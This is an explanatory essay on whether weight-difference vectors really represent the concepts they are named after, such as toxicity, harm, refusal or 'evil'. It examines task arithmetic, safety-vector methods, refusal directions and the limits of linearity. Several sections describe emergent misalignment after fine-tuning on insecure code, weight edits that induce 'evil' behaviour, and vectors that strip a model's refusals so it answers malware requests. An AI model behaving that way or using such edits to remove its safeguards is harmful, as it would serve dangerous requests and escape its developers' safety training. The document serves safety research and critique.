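# When a difference between model weights represents a behavioural concept

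## Weight differences and task arithmetic

A weight-difference vector is calculated by subtracting the weights of one neural network from the corresponding weights of another with the same architecture. Adding this vector to a model's weights, or subtracting it from them, changes the model's behaviour without further training. Researchers have called this practice task arithmetic since 2022. They usually name a vector after the behaviour they hope it controls, such as toxicity, harm, safety or "evil". The edits often work, but it is harder to establish that a vector represents the concept it is named after.

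### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model is in effect a large formula that takes in text and predicts the next piece. Its weights are the constants in the formula. Training sets them, and they stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the intermediate results that the model computes for each input.

A fairly small language model might have 7 billion weights. A list of these weights, θ, gives the coordinates of a point in a space with 7 billion dimensions, called weight space, just as two numbers give a point on a map. Every model with the same architecture is a point in this space, and the difference between two models is an arrow from one point to the other, with a length and a direction. Lengths, angles and sums work as they do in two dimensions. But a direction in weight space does not necessarily mean anything, because a network's output is not a linear function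 of its weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a very common alternative that needs fewer computing resources, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a change to a weight matrix W, ΔW = BA. If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA learns about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) used rank 16 on the model LLaMA-7B and trained only 0.124% of its parameters.

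Multiplying LoRA's matrices B and A gives an ordinary weight difference, so task arithmetic also works with LoRA, but the resulting vector differs from the one full fine-tuning would give. In the reinforcement-learning runs that *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares, LoRA changed the weights about one-seventh as much as full fine-tuning did and left the embedding and output layers unchanged.

### Negation, addition and analogy

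The definitions come from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. A task vector is a fine-tuned model minus its starting model, and an edit adds some multiple of it to a model's weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

θ_new = θ + ατ

If θ is the starting model, α = 0 leaves it unchanged, α = 1 reproduces the fine-tuned model, and intermediate values interpolate between the two. A negative α moves the weights in the opposite direction to fine-tuning, to values that no training run has produced.

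That last operation is negation, which Ilharco and colleagues tested on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. They subtracted the vector for each of eight image-recognition tasks separately from the largest CLIP model. On average, accuracy on the targeted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of image recognition, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Adding task vectors puts several skills into one model. A model with two vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialist models, and a model with all eight added kept 91.2%.

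Analogy is the most ambitious of the three. If A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A) should approximate τ_D. For example, when Amazon reviews are labelled positive or negative but Yelp reviews are unlabelled, a vector for judging Yelp sentiment can be estimated from the one for Amazon sentiment. The estimate adds the difference between a vector from plain text prediction on Yelp and one from plain text prediction on Amazon. In the smallest model tested, this raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9%, while training on real Yelp labels gave 91.1%. The gain is small, but the reasoning matters here because it depends on the assumption that τ_B − τ_A captures only the change of website.

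### The toxicity experiment

Later safety work built on an experiment that Ilharco and colleagues ran on GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI language model from 2019. They fine-tuned the model on posts that scored above 0.8 for toxicity in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments. They subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, generated a thousand texts, and counted how many an automatic classifier judged toxic. Every text began with "I don't care if this is controversial", a phrase they chose to elicit toxic text. To check that the model could still write, they measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rises as a model gets worse at predicting what comes next.

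| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxicity vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to predict toxic comments badly | 0.0% | above 10¹⁰ |

The perplexity of 16.9 is not very informative, because α was chosen as the largest value that kept perplexity within half a point of the original, and 16.9 is exactly that limit. Toxicity did fall, from 4.8% of texts to 0.8%, but the effect is smaller in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the toxicity vector left 2.5% of texts toxic and a random vector left 3.2%, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of a thousand texts.

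The random vector matched the toxicity vector's length in each layer but did not change GPT-2 Large's toxicity, so the size of the edit does not explain the result. Fluency also needs checking because a model that can no longer produce language produces no toxic text, as the last row of the table shows.

Two other explanations are still possible. First, a model trained on toxic comments also learns the genre of online comments, which are short, informal, opinionated and often political. Subtracting the vector makes the model write less like a commenter, and it may well produce fewer insults as a result. Second, the vector includes changes that fine-tuning on any text would cause, and subtracting those may also lower toxicity. The run on non-toxic comments doesn't rule out either explanation, because the paper used it only as an alternative way to detoxify the model and never subtracted its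 vector. It does count against the simplest version of the genre explanation, since training on polite comments also lowered toxicity. A control run identical except for the toxicity of the comments would separate these explanations.

### How unusual is it for two directions to agree?

Researchers compare directions in weight space by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

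cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. Length plays no part.

In high dimensions, two random vectors are almost always nearly perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis, and scale the second to length 1, the cosine of the angle between them is the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its D coordinates add up to 1, and all directions are equally likely, so each square averages 1/D. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√D in size, which is about 0.00001 for 7 billion weights.

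The random vector in the toxicity experiment is an easy control to beat. GPT-2 Large has about 774 million weights, so a random direction has a typical cosine of 0.00004 with the toxicity vector, or with any other direction that training might produce. Beating this control shows that the toxicity vector's direction matters, but not which property that direction represents.

The same caution applies to cosines between two trained vectors. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares LoRA updates from different training methods on a 4-billion-weight model. The updates from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and from a variant that filters out bad examples had a cosine of 0.977. The cosine between supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, was only about 0.06. The paper reasonably calls those two updates orthogonal, but 0.06 is still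 nearly 4,000 times the chance level for random vectors of that size. Updates can overlap slightly just because the runs start from the same model and adjust the same layers, so a cosine far above chance does not show that two vectors share a concept.

### From toxic comments to "harm"

Later work used the same arithmetic but applied the term "task" more broadly. In *Safety Arithmetic*, Hazra, Layek and colleagues (2024) describe their approach as "treating harmfulness as a specific task". They fine-tune a chat model on harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtract the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights to get a harm vector. They keep the 10% of its entries with the largest absolute values, set the rest to zero, and subtract a multiple of the result from the weights of the model they want to make safer. A second stage adds a steering vector to the model's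 activations as it runs.

The measure is attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that draw an unsafe response, as judged by GPT-4. For the chat version of Llama 2 on the AdvBench test set, the rate fell from 19.8% to 12.9% with the trimmed harm vector alone, and to 6.2% with both stages. Subtracting the untrimmed vector raised it to 21.7%. Across two chat models and five test sets, untrimmed subtraction raised the rate in nine of the ten cases, by between 0.4 and 3 percentage points. On three models that others had already fine-tuned for maths or code, it lowered the rate every time, in one case from 79.6% to 50.8% on AdvBench.

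The harm vector's effect on safety changes sign depending on how the vector is trimmed and which model receives it, which is hard to reconcile with the vector simply being the harm direction. Hazra and colleagues also did not include a random vector or a fine-tune on harmless questions among their baselines, and they produced the harm vector using questions from NicheHazardQA, one of their five test sets.

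A year later, some of the same researchers reused this method in *ProSocialAlign* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tune a model on harmful question-and-answer pairs, subtract the starting model's weights, keep the largest entries of the difference and subtract a multiple of them. Their second stage changes the output instead of the activations, by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities by those of a second model trained to favour qualities such as empathy and truthfulness.

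Their results for the subtraction alone are uneven. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, subtraction lowered attack success on Mistral 7B to 0.39, from 0.50 with a prompt but no edit. In the economic-harm category, attack success fell from 0.90 to 0.53, but it rose from 0.33 to 0.37 for privacy violations and from 0.27 to 0.30 for adult content. With about thirty prompts per category, each rise amounts to one prompt and is best read as no change. Still, one would expect a direction for harm in general to lower attack success in those categories too. Llama 3's attack success was close to zero before any edit, so the method had little room to lower it.

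In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) apply task arithmetic to single character traits. They derive weight edits from activations without fine-tuning, and test ordinary task vectors for comparison. Adding the ordinary task vector for "evil" to Llama 3.1 raised its score for evil responses from 0 to 95.6 out of 100. It also lowered the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 77.1% to 60.0%, although the trait has no obvious connection to maths. The sycophancy vector lowered accuracy by about one point.

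### Three ways to build the vector

Each vector so far is the weights of a model fine-tuned to be harmful (or toxic, or evil) minus the weights it started from. Such a vector contains everything the fine-tuning changed, and its content depends on the starting model. Ilharco's team started with a raw pretrained model. Hazra's team started with a chat model that already refused harmful requests, which they confusingly call the "base" model. Training that model on harmful answers may do little more than switch off its refusals, and a vector that does this doesn't obviously represent harm.

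Another construction subtracts the base model's weights from an aligned model's, where "base" here means the pretrained model before it learned to chat or refuse. Developers often release both, so the vector can be computed without further training. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) mentions one use, a method that projects LoRA updates onto the subspace separating aligned from base weights. The problem is that the difference between the two models includes the chat format, instruction following and the developer's chosen tone, as well as any safety training.

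A vector's name does not always show how it was computed. In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026) define a safety vector as an aligned model's weights minus an unsafe model's. Because breaking safety is much easier than building it, they fine-tune the aligned model on 500 harmful queries and answers, take the harmful-minus-start difference, and reverse its sign. They acknowledge that the vector contains more than safety, including a part that damages general ability. They tested an earlier method, which adds the whole safety vector, on a Llama 3.1 model fine-tuned to sort questions by topic. Refusals on AdvBench rose from 4% to 33%, but sorting accuracy fell from 63% to 25%.

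The remaining construction subtracts one fine-tune from its opposite, such as truthful minus untruthful. If one run moves the weights by g + c and the other by g − c, where c is the concept and g is everything the runs share, the difference is 2c. Any other change that differs between the runs remains in the result.

Early versions of this method used LoRA updates. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (2023), subtracting an update made a model decline a request to insult someone online, which it had previously answered with an insult. Hu and colleagues applied the idea to truthfulness. They trained an "expert" on ordinary instructions and an "anti-expert" on untruthful answers to the same instructions, then subtracted a fraction of the anti-expert from the expert. The fraction could be at most 0.2, because larger ones made the text degenerate. The anti-expert's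 training had also taught it to write fluently, and plain subtraction removes that ability too. Subtracting only the part of the anti-expert's update that was not common to both raised the share of truthful answers from 31.3% to 34.6%, against 32.3% for plain subtraction. The two training sets in that experiment differed in more than truthfulness, because GPT-4 wrote the expert's answers and GPT-3.5 wrote the false ones.

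Fine-tuning for opposite behaviours need not change a model's weights in opposite directions. *Continuous Language Model Interpolation for Dynamic and Controllable Text Generation* (2024) covers models fine-tuned for sentiment, politeness, formality and other attributes. The polite and impolite models were the two farthest from the rest. Something they share, perhaps their source of text, seems to separate them from the others.

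### What the name refers to

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In the best-known case, a model fine-tuned on insecure code gives malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming.

A vector from such a run could reasonably be named "insecure code", after its dataset, or "misalignment", after its effect. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) suggests a third name, "misalignment persona". In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the LoRA update from insecure code aligned with a misalignment persona direction 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, and that direction existed before fine-tuning. *Personality Vector* (2025) similarly suggests that vectors for traits such as extraversion may bring out features the model already has, without fully encoding the traits. A vector that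 triggers a concept is useful, but it doesn't necessarily represent that concept. What evidence would show that a weight difference represents the concept it is named after, and not just the data that produced it or a behaviour it triggers?

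## What it would mean for a weight difference to represent a concept

When researchers call a weight difference "the harmfulness direction", they usually rely on a short inference:

1. Someone trained a model on harmful data.
2. The model became harmful.
3. Its weights moved by τ.
4. Therefore τ is the harmfulness direction.

The first three statements can be true while the conclusion is false. τ is everything the run changed, and the label describes only one part of it. Suppose τ = c + g, where c comes from the harmfulness of the data and g from everything else, such as the data's topics, the format of its answers, the random seed, and the drift that any further training would cause. The conclusion follows only if g is small, or at least irrelevant to the behaviour, and nothing in the premises supports that.

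Sometimes g is most of the vector. *ACLArena* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that went through reinforcement learning in four domains, one after another. Each later task vector also contained all the earlier training, so the high cosines between some of the vectors were not evidence that the tasks were similar. Once the researchers isolated what each stage had added, no two stages had a cosine above 0.004 in absolute value. *Domain Arithmetic* (2026) reports something similar for models that control robots. Fine-tuning on one demonstration in a new environment gave a vector that split roughly into a task part and an environment part. The task part was much larger, so naming the vector after the new environment would have described only the smaller part.

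Harmful behaviour after training on harmful data may not come from the harm in the data. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code, and separately on the same kind of code presented as teaching material. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from zero in the starting model to 1.8% to 5.2% in the insecure-code runs and 4.5% to 8.0% in the educational runs. These rates are low, and earlier work found that the educational framing removes most of the effect, so I wouldn't read much into the educational runs scoring higher. But a researcher who had only the insecure-code run would have had all three premises and no way to notice that the harm in the data might not be the cause.

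The word "harmful" also means different things when applied to data and to models. Harmful data may be a set of dangerous questions with helpful answers, while a harmful model may be one that no longer refuses. Neither meaning is obviously the same as the concept of harm.

### What "represents" could mean for weights

Scientists use "represents" in weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest sense that *Use and usability* (2026) lists, an internal state represents anything it carries information about, as a heart rate represents excitement. A harm vector meets this standard if it differs in any systematic way from the vectors of harmless runs. The standard is too weak, because the difference might be due to longer answers in the harmful dataset.

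Stricter definitions also require the state to play a role in the model's processing. Harding's 2023 criteria, discussed in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require a pattern of activations to carry information about a property and the model to use that information in its task. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) proposes two similar conditions. The part of the model must become active for instances of the concept, and removing or changing that part must remove or change the concept's role in the model's predictions.

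Only the condition about removal applies directly to a weight difference. A researcher can check whether activations track harm because they vary from prompt to prompt. A weight difference is the same for every prompt, so evidence that it represents a concept has to come from adding the vector, subtracting it, and comparing it with vectors from other runs.

### Six claims and what would refute them

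"This vector represents harmfulness" makes at least six claims, and some can be true of a vector without the others. Much of the testing relies on two controls. One is a random vector of the same length (a norm-matched random vector), as in the toxicity experiment. The other is a matched control run, which uses the same prompts, format, objective and recipe as the run of interest and differs only in the concept.

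| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Induction: adding the vector produces the behaviour | The behaviour rises no more than it does with a random vector or the control run's vector |
| Removal: subtracting the vector reduces the behaviour | The behaviour stays, or goes only when the model can no longer write sensibly |
| Specificity: the vector changes little else | Unrelated abilities or neighbouring behaviours change substantially too |
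| Transfer: the vector works on prompts and domains absent from training | The effect disappears outside the training topics or format |
| Reproducibility: independent runs recover the same vector | New seeds and new examples of the concept give vectors no more alike than control runs do |
| Dose: the effect grows with α | The effect stalls or reverses while the model is still fluent |

The "evil" vector that Perin and colleagues tested meets the induction criterion but does poorly on specificity, because it also made the model worse at maths. The untrimmed harm vector of Hazra and colleagues fails the removal criterion in most of their tests on chat models.

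Nadaf runs almost all of these tests, although mostly on activations. Nadaf gave the model identical answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activations gave a small "persona" subspace for each of four unrelated domains, and the four subspaces overlapped far more than expected by chance. Adding the subspace to the untouched model produced misaligned answers, and their share rose to 45.4% as the addition was made stronger, while a norm-matched random vector had no such effect. Removing the subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Misaligned models from independent runs shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 by chance.

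Removing the subspace was not specific, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data. When Nadaf removed the same subspace from the weight updates instead of the activations, misalignment stayed at about 27%. Three different edits to the finished weights also left the disposition in place. These results come from one model of one size, but they show that a good direction in activation space may not give a good edit in weight space.

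Some weight edits are more specific. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers deleted a sparse set of weights before fine-tuning. They chose the weights using one narrow harmful domain, and deleting them also reduced emergent misalignment from other domains. The model could still learn the narrow behaviour. However, the experiment identified a set of individual weights, not a vector that could be added to induce harm.

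### A vector that makes the model comply with everything

Suppose a team fine-tunes a chat model on dangerous questions paired with answers that comply, and the model learns only to comply with every request. The team subtracts the starting weights from the fine-tuned weights and calls the result a harm vector.

This vector would meet most of the criteria on the list. Adding it makes the model answer requests for malware, and subtracting it makes the model refuse more. Its effect extends to dangerous topics that the training data never mentioned and grows with α, and a second training run would probably teach the model the same thing. The vector may even pass the usual specificity check, because a model can do school maths without its refusals.

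Only tests of neighbouring behaviour reveal the mistake, by showing that "compliance" describes the vector better than "harm". Chat models sometimes refuse innocent requests, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and this vector would remove those refusals too. The modified model still gives good answers to ordinary health questions, whereas a model with harmful aims might not. It also still answers yes when asked whether a request for malware could hurt people.

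A test set of only dangerous requests can't reveal the difference. The set also needs harmless requests that the starting model refuses, and ordinary questions where any harmful content in the answer would come from the model rather than the question.

### Recognising harm, refusing and causing it

At least four things are called harmfulness: harmful output, failure to refuse, recognition of harm, and toxic wording. A model can explain in polite language how to poison someone. It can also quote a slur in a guide for moderators, which is toxic wording with no harmful purpose. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) scored refusal by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and scored harmful content separately with a classifier. In its experiments, adding a "refusal direction" to the activations made models refuse harmless instructions.

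Researchers often assumed that this direction also stood for harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by reading activations at two places: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn. When a model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction resembled those for other harmful requests, but at the end of the prompt they resembled those for other accepted requests. The activations therefore tracked harm at the first position and whether the model would refuse at the second.

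Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". In Llama 2, the cosine between the two directions was only about 0.1, according to their slides.

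Another possible explanation for the refusal direction result is that the direction simply makes words like "No" more likely, whatever the model has concluded about the request. Steering a harmful request along it also produces "No", which fits this explanation. When a reader raised a related point on LessWrong, Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal" is mainly a functional name, and that the direction may work at the shallow level of refusal words. The evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement is stronger, because the answer moved in the opposite direction to the one a pull towards refusal would produce.

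The most important result for weight differences comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had minimal impact on its internal judgement of harm. The resulting weight difference therefore changes whether the model refuses but has little effect on whether it recognises harm. The same may well be true of Hazra and colleagues' harm vector, although they did not test whether the model still recognised harm.

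The distinction has practical uses. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that links the two directions so that jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) are less able to suppress refusal. A harm vector that mixes the two directions would not reliably show which of them this training had changed.

### Is harmfulness one thing?

Even recognition of harm may be too broad to have a single direction. Employment scams, racial hatred and weapons have little in common apart from being harmful. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (*Death by a Thousand Directions*, 2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 subconcepts of harm on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, and the weights of a linear probe give a direction. They used ten prompts for each subconcept, and ten ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset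 as safe examples.

The 55 directions were nearly the same. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. On its own, this is strong evidence for one general harmfulness direction.

The shared safe examples weaken it considerably. A probe's direction points roughly from the average safe activation s to the average activation h_k for subconcept k. If h̄ is the average over all 55 subconcepts, then

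h_k − s = (h̄ − s) + (h_k − h̄)

The term h̄ − s is the same for every subconcept, and it contains everything that distinguishes the harmful dataset from Alpaca, including phrasing, length and source as well as harm. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns of the same problem in steering vectors, where contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax and answer format. A useful control would train 55 probes for harmless topics, such as cookery and chess, against the same ten Alpaca instructions. If those directions also collapsed into one, the collapse of the harmful directions would be little evidence about harm.

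Other results in the study are evidence against a single direction. The researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on the rest. Average accuracy fell only from about 0.90 to 0.87, so there was still plenty of information about each subconcept in other directions. When they grouped the 55 directions by similarity, the groups matched the dataset's broad categories no better than chance.

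Interventions also had mixed results. Steering Llama along the dominant direction cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak method from 94% to 50%, but the method succeeded every time against a Qwen model, with or without steering. Removing the 55-direction subspace from Llama raised the share of safe answers only from 89% to 91%. Shah and colleagues suggest that other dimensions of harm remained in the model.

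Zhao's team reached nearly the opposite view about recognition, reporting in a LessWrong post that harmfulness directions vary between risk categories while refusal directions are more consistent. Perhaps models rely more on shared machinery to produce harm than to recognise it, since the weight-deletion experiment and Nadaf's persona subspace both suggest sharing across domains. This difference would explain why a harm vector can work on several kinds of attack without containing a general concept of harm. It would also make it less surprising that categories such as privacy violations barely responded to the subtraction in *ProSocialAlign*.

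### Many directions for one behaviour

"The harmfulness direction" also assumes that there is only one. A network with two weights is enough to show why that fails. Let

y = w₁ · w₂ · x

and start from w₁ = w₂ = 1, so that y = x. Suppose that training should double the output. One run raises w₁ to 2, and its vector is τ_A = (1, 0). Another run raises w₂ to 2, and its vector is τ_B = (0, 1). Both give y = 2x for every input. If we add only a fraction α of either vector, both give y = (1 + α)x, so their dose curves are identical as well. But the cosine between them is 0.

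A run that ended at w₁ = −2 and w₂ = −1 would also double the output, but its vector, (−3, −2), has a cosine of −0.83 with τ_A. Nothing determines which of these vectors is the doubling direction.

Cosines also depend on the arbitrary scale of each weight. Adding the edit (1, 1) to the original weights (1, 1) gives y = 4x, and adding (1, −1) gives y = 0. These two edits are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Multiplying w₁ by 10 and dividing w₂ by 10 changes the original weights to (10, 0.1) without changing the function they compute. The same rescaling turns the edits into (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1), which still give 4x and 0 but have a cosine of 0.9998.

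Real networks have many versions of this freedom. In their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) give the general form for two linear layers. For any invertible matrix G,

(W₂G⁻¹)(GW₁)x = W₂W₁x

The matrices that determine where a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, directs its attention can similarly be changed without changing the function the network computes. In a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number without changing the function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this rule and a second one, that reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their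 weights, does not change the function either. A layer with n units has n! orderings, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) multiplies these across layers to count the equivalent versions of a simple network. For a single layer of 4,096 units, the count has about 13,000 digits.

Part of this problem doesn't arise for fine-tunes of the same model, because they inherit the order and scale of its units. Researchers can subtract their weights directly, whereas separately trained models may need their units matched first. But the two runs in the example also started from the same weights, and the changes that doubled their output were still perpendicular to each other.

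Tests also leave ambiguity because they cover only some inputs. For a small edit τ, the change in a model's outputs on a set of prompts is approximately Jτ, where the matrix J holds the sensitivity of each output to each weight. If Jv = 0, then τ and τ + v give approximately the same results on those prompts. A hundred prompts with 32,000 next-token scores each impose at most 3.2 million conditions on the edit, so in a model with 7 billion weights, v can vary in at least 6.99 billion dimensions. Many of these changes would affect outputs on other prompts, which is a good reason to test transfer widely.

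Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make this argument for vectors that researchers add to activations. They conclude that behaviour alone can't establish which direction represents a trait. They also compared vectors from two extraction methods across five traits and two models, and measured only small differences in behaviour even though the cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. I find the algebra more convincing than the experiment. Two vectors that point in largely opposite directions should have opposite effects if either has much effect, so some of the similarity in behaviour may come from weak steering.

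### What independent runs have in common

Reproducibility is the hardest claim to test, because two LoRA runs can learn the same behaviour and still produce almost perpendicular updates. In LoRA's product BA, A determines which input directions the update depends on, and B determines which output directions it changes. A is initialised randomly and changes little during training, so updates from runs with different seeds depend on different input directions.

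In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, two seeds with the same data and loss gave updates with cosines between 0.07 and 0.36, depending on the learning rate, but their strongest output directions agreed at 0.99. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.026 between seeds, although the changes in the models' final predictions correlated at 0.93. It recommends comparing such updates by their activations instead of their weights.

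A low cosine therefore doesn't show that two LoRA runs learned different things. Small variations in overlap are also weak evidence about content. *Mostly Reading* (2026) compares 150 LoRA updates, each from a different document. Similarity between the documents explained only about 1.5% of the variation in how much their updates overlapped.

Full fine-tuning has no random matrix A, and its vectors are more reproducible. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, repeated runs on two small models with new seeds and new samples of data. Vectors from runs on the same kind of data (instructions, Wikipedia text or code) had cosines between 0.08 and 0.42, compared with at most 0.006 for vectors from different kinds. Independent runs clearly recover something in common, even if most of each vector is particular to its run.

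That something need not be a concept. Altaf also trained a model on Wikipedia articles whose words were in random order. On the Qwen model, the cosine between the scrambled and unscrambled runs was 0.068, nearly as high as the 0.080 between two unscrambled runs. The scrambled and unscrambled runs used the same documents, while the two unscrambled runs shared only 1% of theirs.

A control on preference training separates these influences better. Altaf trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the run with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. The swapped run learned no preference, choosing correctly on 51% of held-out pairs. Its vector still had a cosine of 0.040 with the genuine run on the same examples, but only 0.001 with a second genuine run that shared 16% of those examples. The two genuine runs had a cosine of 0.084 with each other. Together, these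 results are what one would expect if the genuine runs shared a component for the preference itself, which their cosine alone could not show.

Comparing the effects of weight differences avoids having to choose weight coordinates. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, measured how fine-tuning changed the match between a fixed set of images and captions in six vision-language models. The models have different architectures, so their weights can't be compared. The changes had an average cosine of 0.47 when different models learned the same task, and 0.23 when one model learned different tasks. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) applies a similar idea inside misaligned language models, where activations from three shared locations in one fine-tune could partly replace those in another. The equivalent test for a harm vector would check whether independent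 runs have the same effect on the answers to each kind of request: harmful, harmless and wrongly refused.

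## When adding and subtracting weights behaves linearly

Task arithmetic assumes that halving a weight difference halves its effect on behaviour, that adding two differences adds their effects, and that subtracting a difference has the opposite effect. This would hold exactly if a network's output were a linear function of its weights. It isn't, but the usual justification is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the output stays approximately linear.

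### First and second order

Let f(x; θ) be a number that a model with weights θ computes from a prompt x, such as the score it gives to a refusal. The gradient ∇f lists how fast that number changes as each weight changes. For a small move along a vector τ,

f(x; θ + ατ) ≈ f(x; θ) + α ∇f(x; θ)·τ

For a given prompt, ∇f·τ is a fixed number, so doubling α doubles the change in f, and flipping the sign of α reverses it. With two vectors, the change is α₁∇f·τ₁ + α₂∇f·τ₂, so neither vector alters the effect of the other. Negation, addition and analogy all follow from these properties.

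For larger moves, the next term of the expansion, ½α²τᵀHτ, also matters. The matrix H holds the second derivatives of f, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights move. Because α² is positive whether we add the vector or subtract it, this term shifts the output in the same direction in both cases.

Suppose that a behaviour score changes by α − 0.4α²:

| α | Linear prediction | Change with curvature |
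|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.104 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.096 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

At α = ±0.1, adding and subtracting the vector have nearly equal and opposite effects. At full strength, subtraction has more than twice the effect of addition, and by α = 2.5 adding the vector has no net effect. If the curvature had the opposite sign, addition would have the larger effect. Evidence that adding a vector induces a behaviour is therefore weak evidence that subtracting it will remove the behaviour.

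With enough curvature, adding and subtracting a vector can move the score in the same direction. For example, if the score changes by 0.3α + 0.4α², adding the vector (α = 1) raises it by 0.7 and subtracting the vector (α = −1) raises it by 0.1. This might be why subtracting Hazra and colleagues' untrimmed harm vector made chat models slightly less safe, although nobody seems to have checked.

Linearity is easy to check by scoring the model at its starting weights and after adding and subtracting the same weight difference, scaled by α. Half the difference between the scores at +α and −α isolates the linear part, and the average of those two scores minus the starting score isolates the curvature. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, applied this split to random weight changes in a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The linear part dominated when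 the typical change to each weight was about 0.0001. With larger changes, curvature dominated and every direction they tried made the model worse. On one set of science questions, curvature dominated at every scale. Random directions may curve differently from trained ones, so 0.0001 isn't a safe limit for task vectors.

### Linear layers in a nonlinear model

The earlier two-weight network, y = w₁ · w₂ · x, shows one source of the curvature. With both weights at 1, raising either to 2 adds x to the output, but raising both adds 3x rather than 2x. This happens because the second weight multiplies the first one's output, even though y is exactly linear in each weight while the other stays fixed.

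Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs*, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of Llama 2 along the line from the starting model to each of three versions, fine-tuned for maths, coding and translation. If a model were linear, its output features would change in proportion to the distance moved. The whole models clearly departed from this rule, but single layers, attention blocks and feed-forward blocks followed it closely when their inputs were held fixed. In a running model the inputs change, because each layer alters what the next one receives. The test covered only α between 0 and 1, so it doesn't show whether the layers remain linear under subtraction.

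Adding a penalty during training can keep fine-tuning in the linear range. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) used a penalty proportional to the squared distance from the starting weights. They proved a limit on how far the resulting model can stray from its linear approximation, assuming a squared-error loss. Fine-tuning isn't guaranteed to stay linear without a penalty, but the model learns its task less well if the penalty is too strong.

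### Why linearity alone does not explain task arithmetic

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the linear explanation directly. They replaced CLIP, the image-and-text model from the first task-arithmetic experiments, with its first-order approximation around the starting weights. The replacement is still a nonlinear function of the image, but it is exactly linear in the weights. (The "tangent space" of the title is the set of functions that such a model can compute.)

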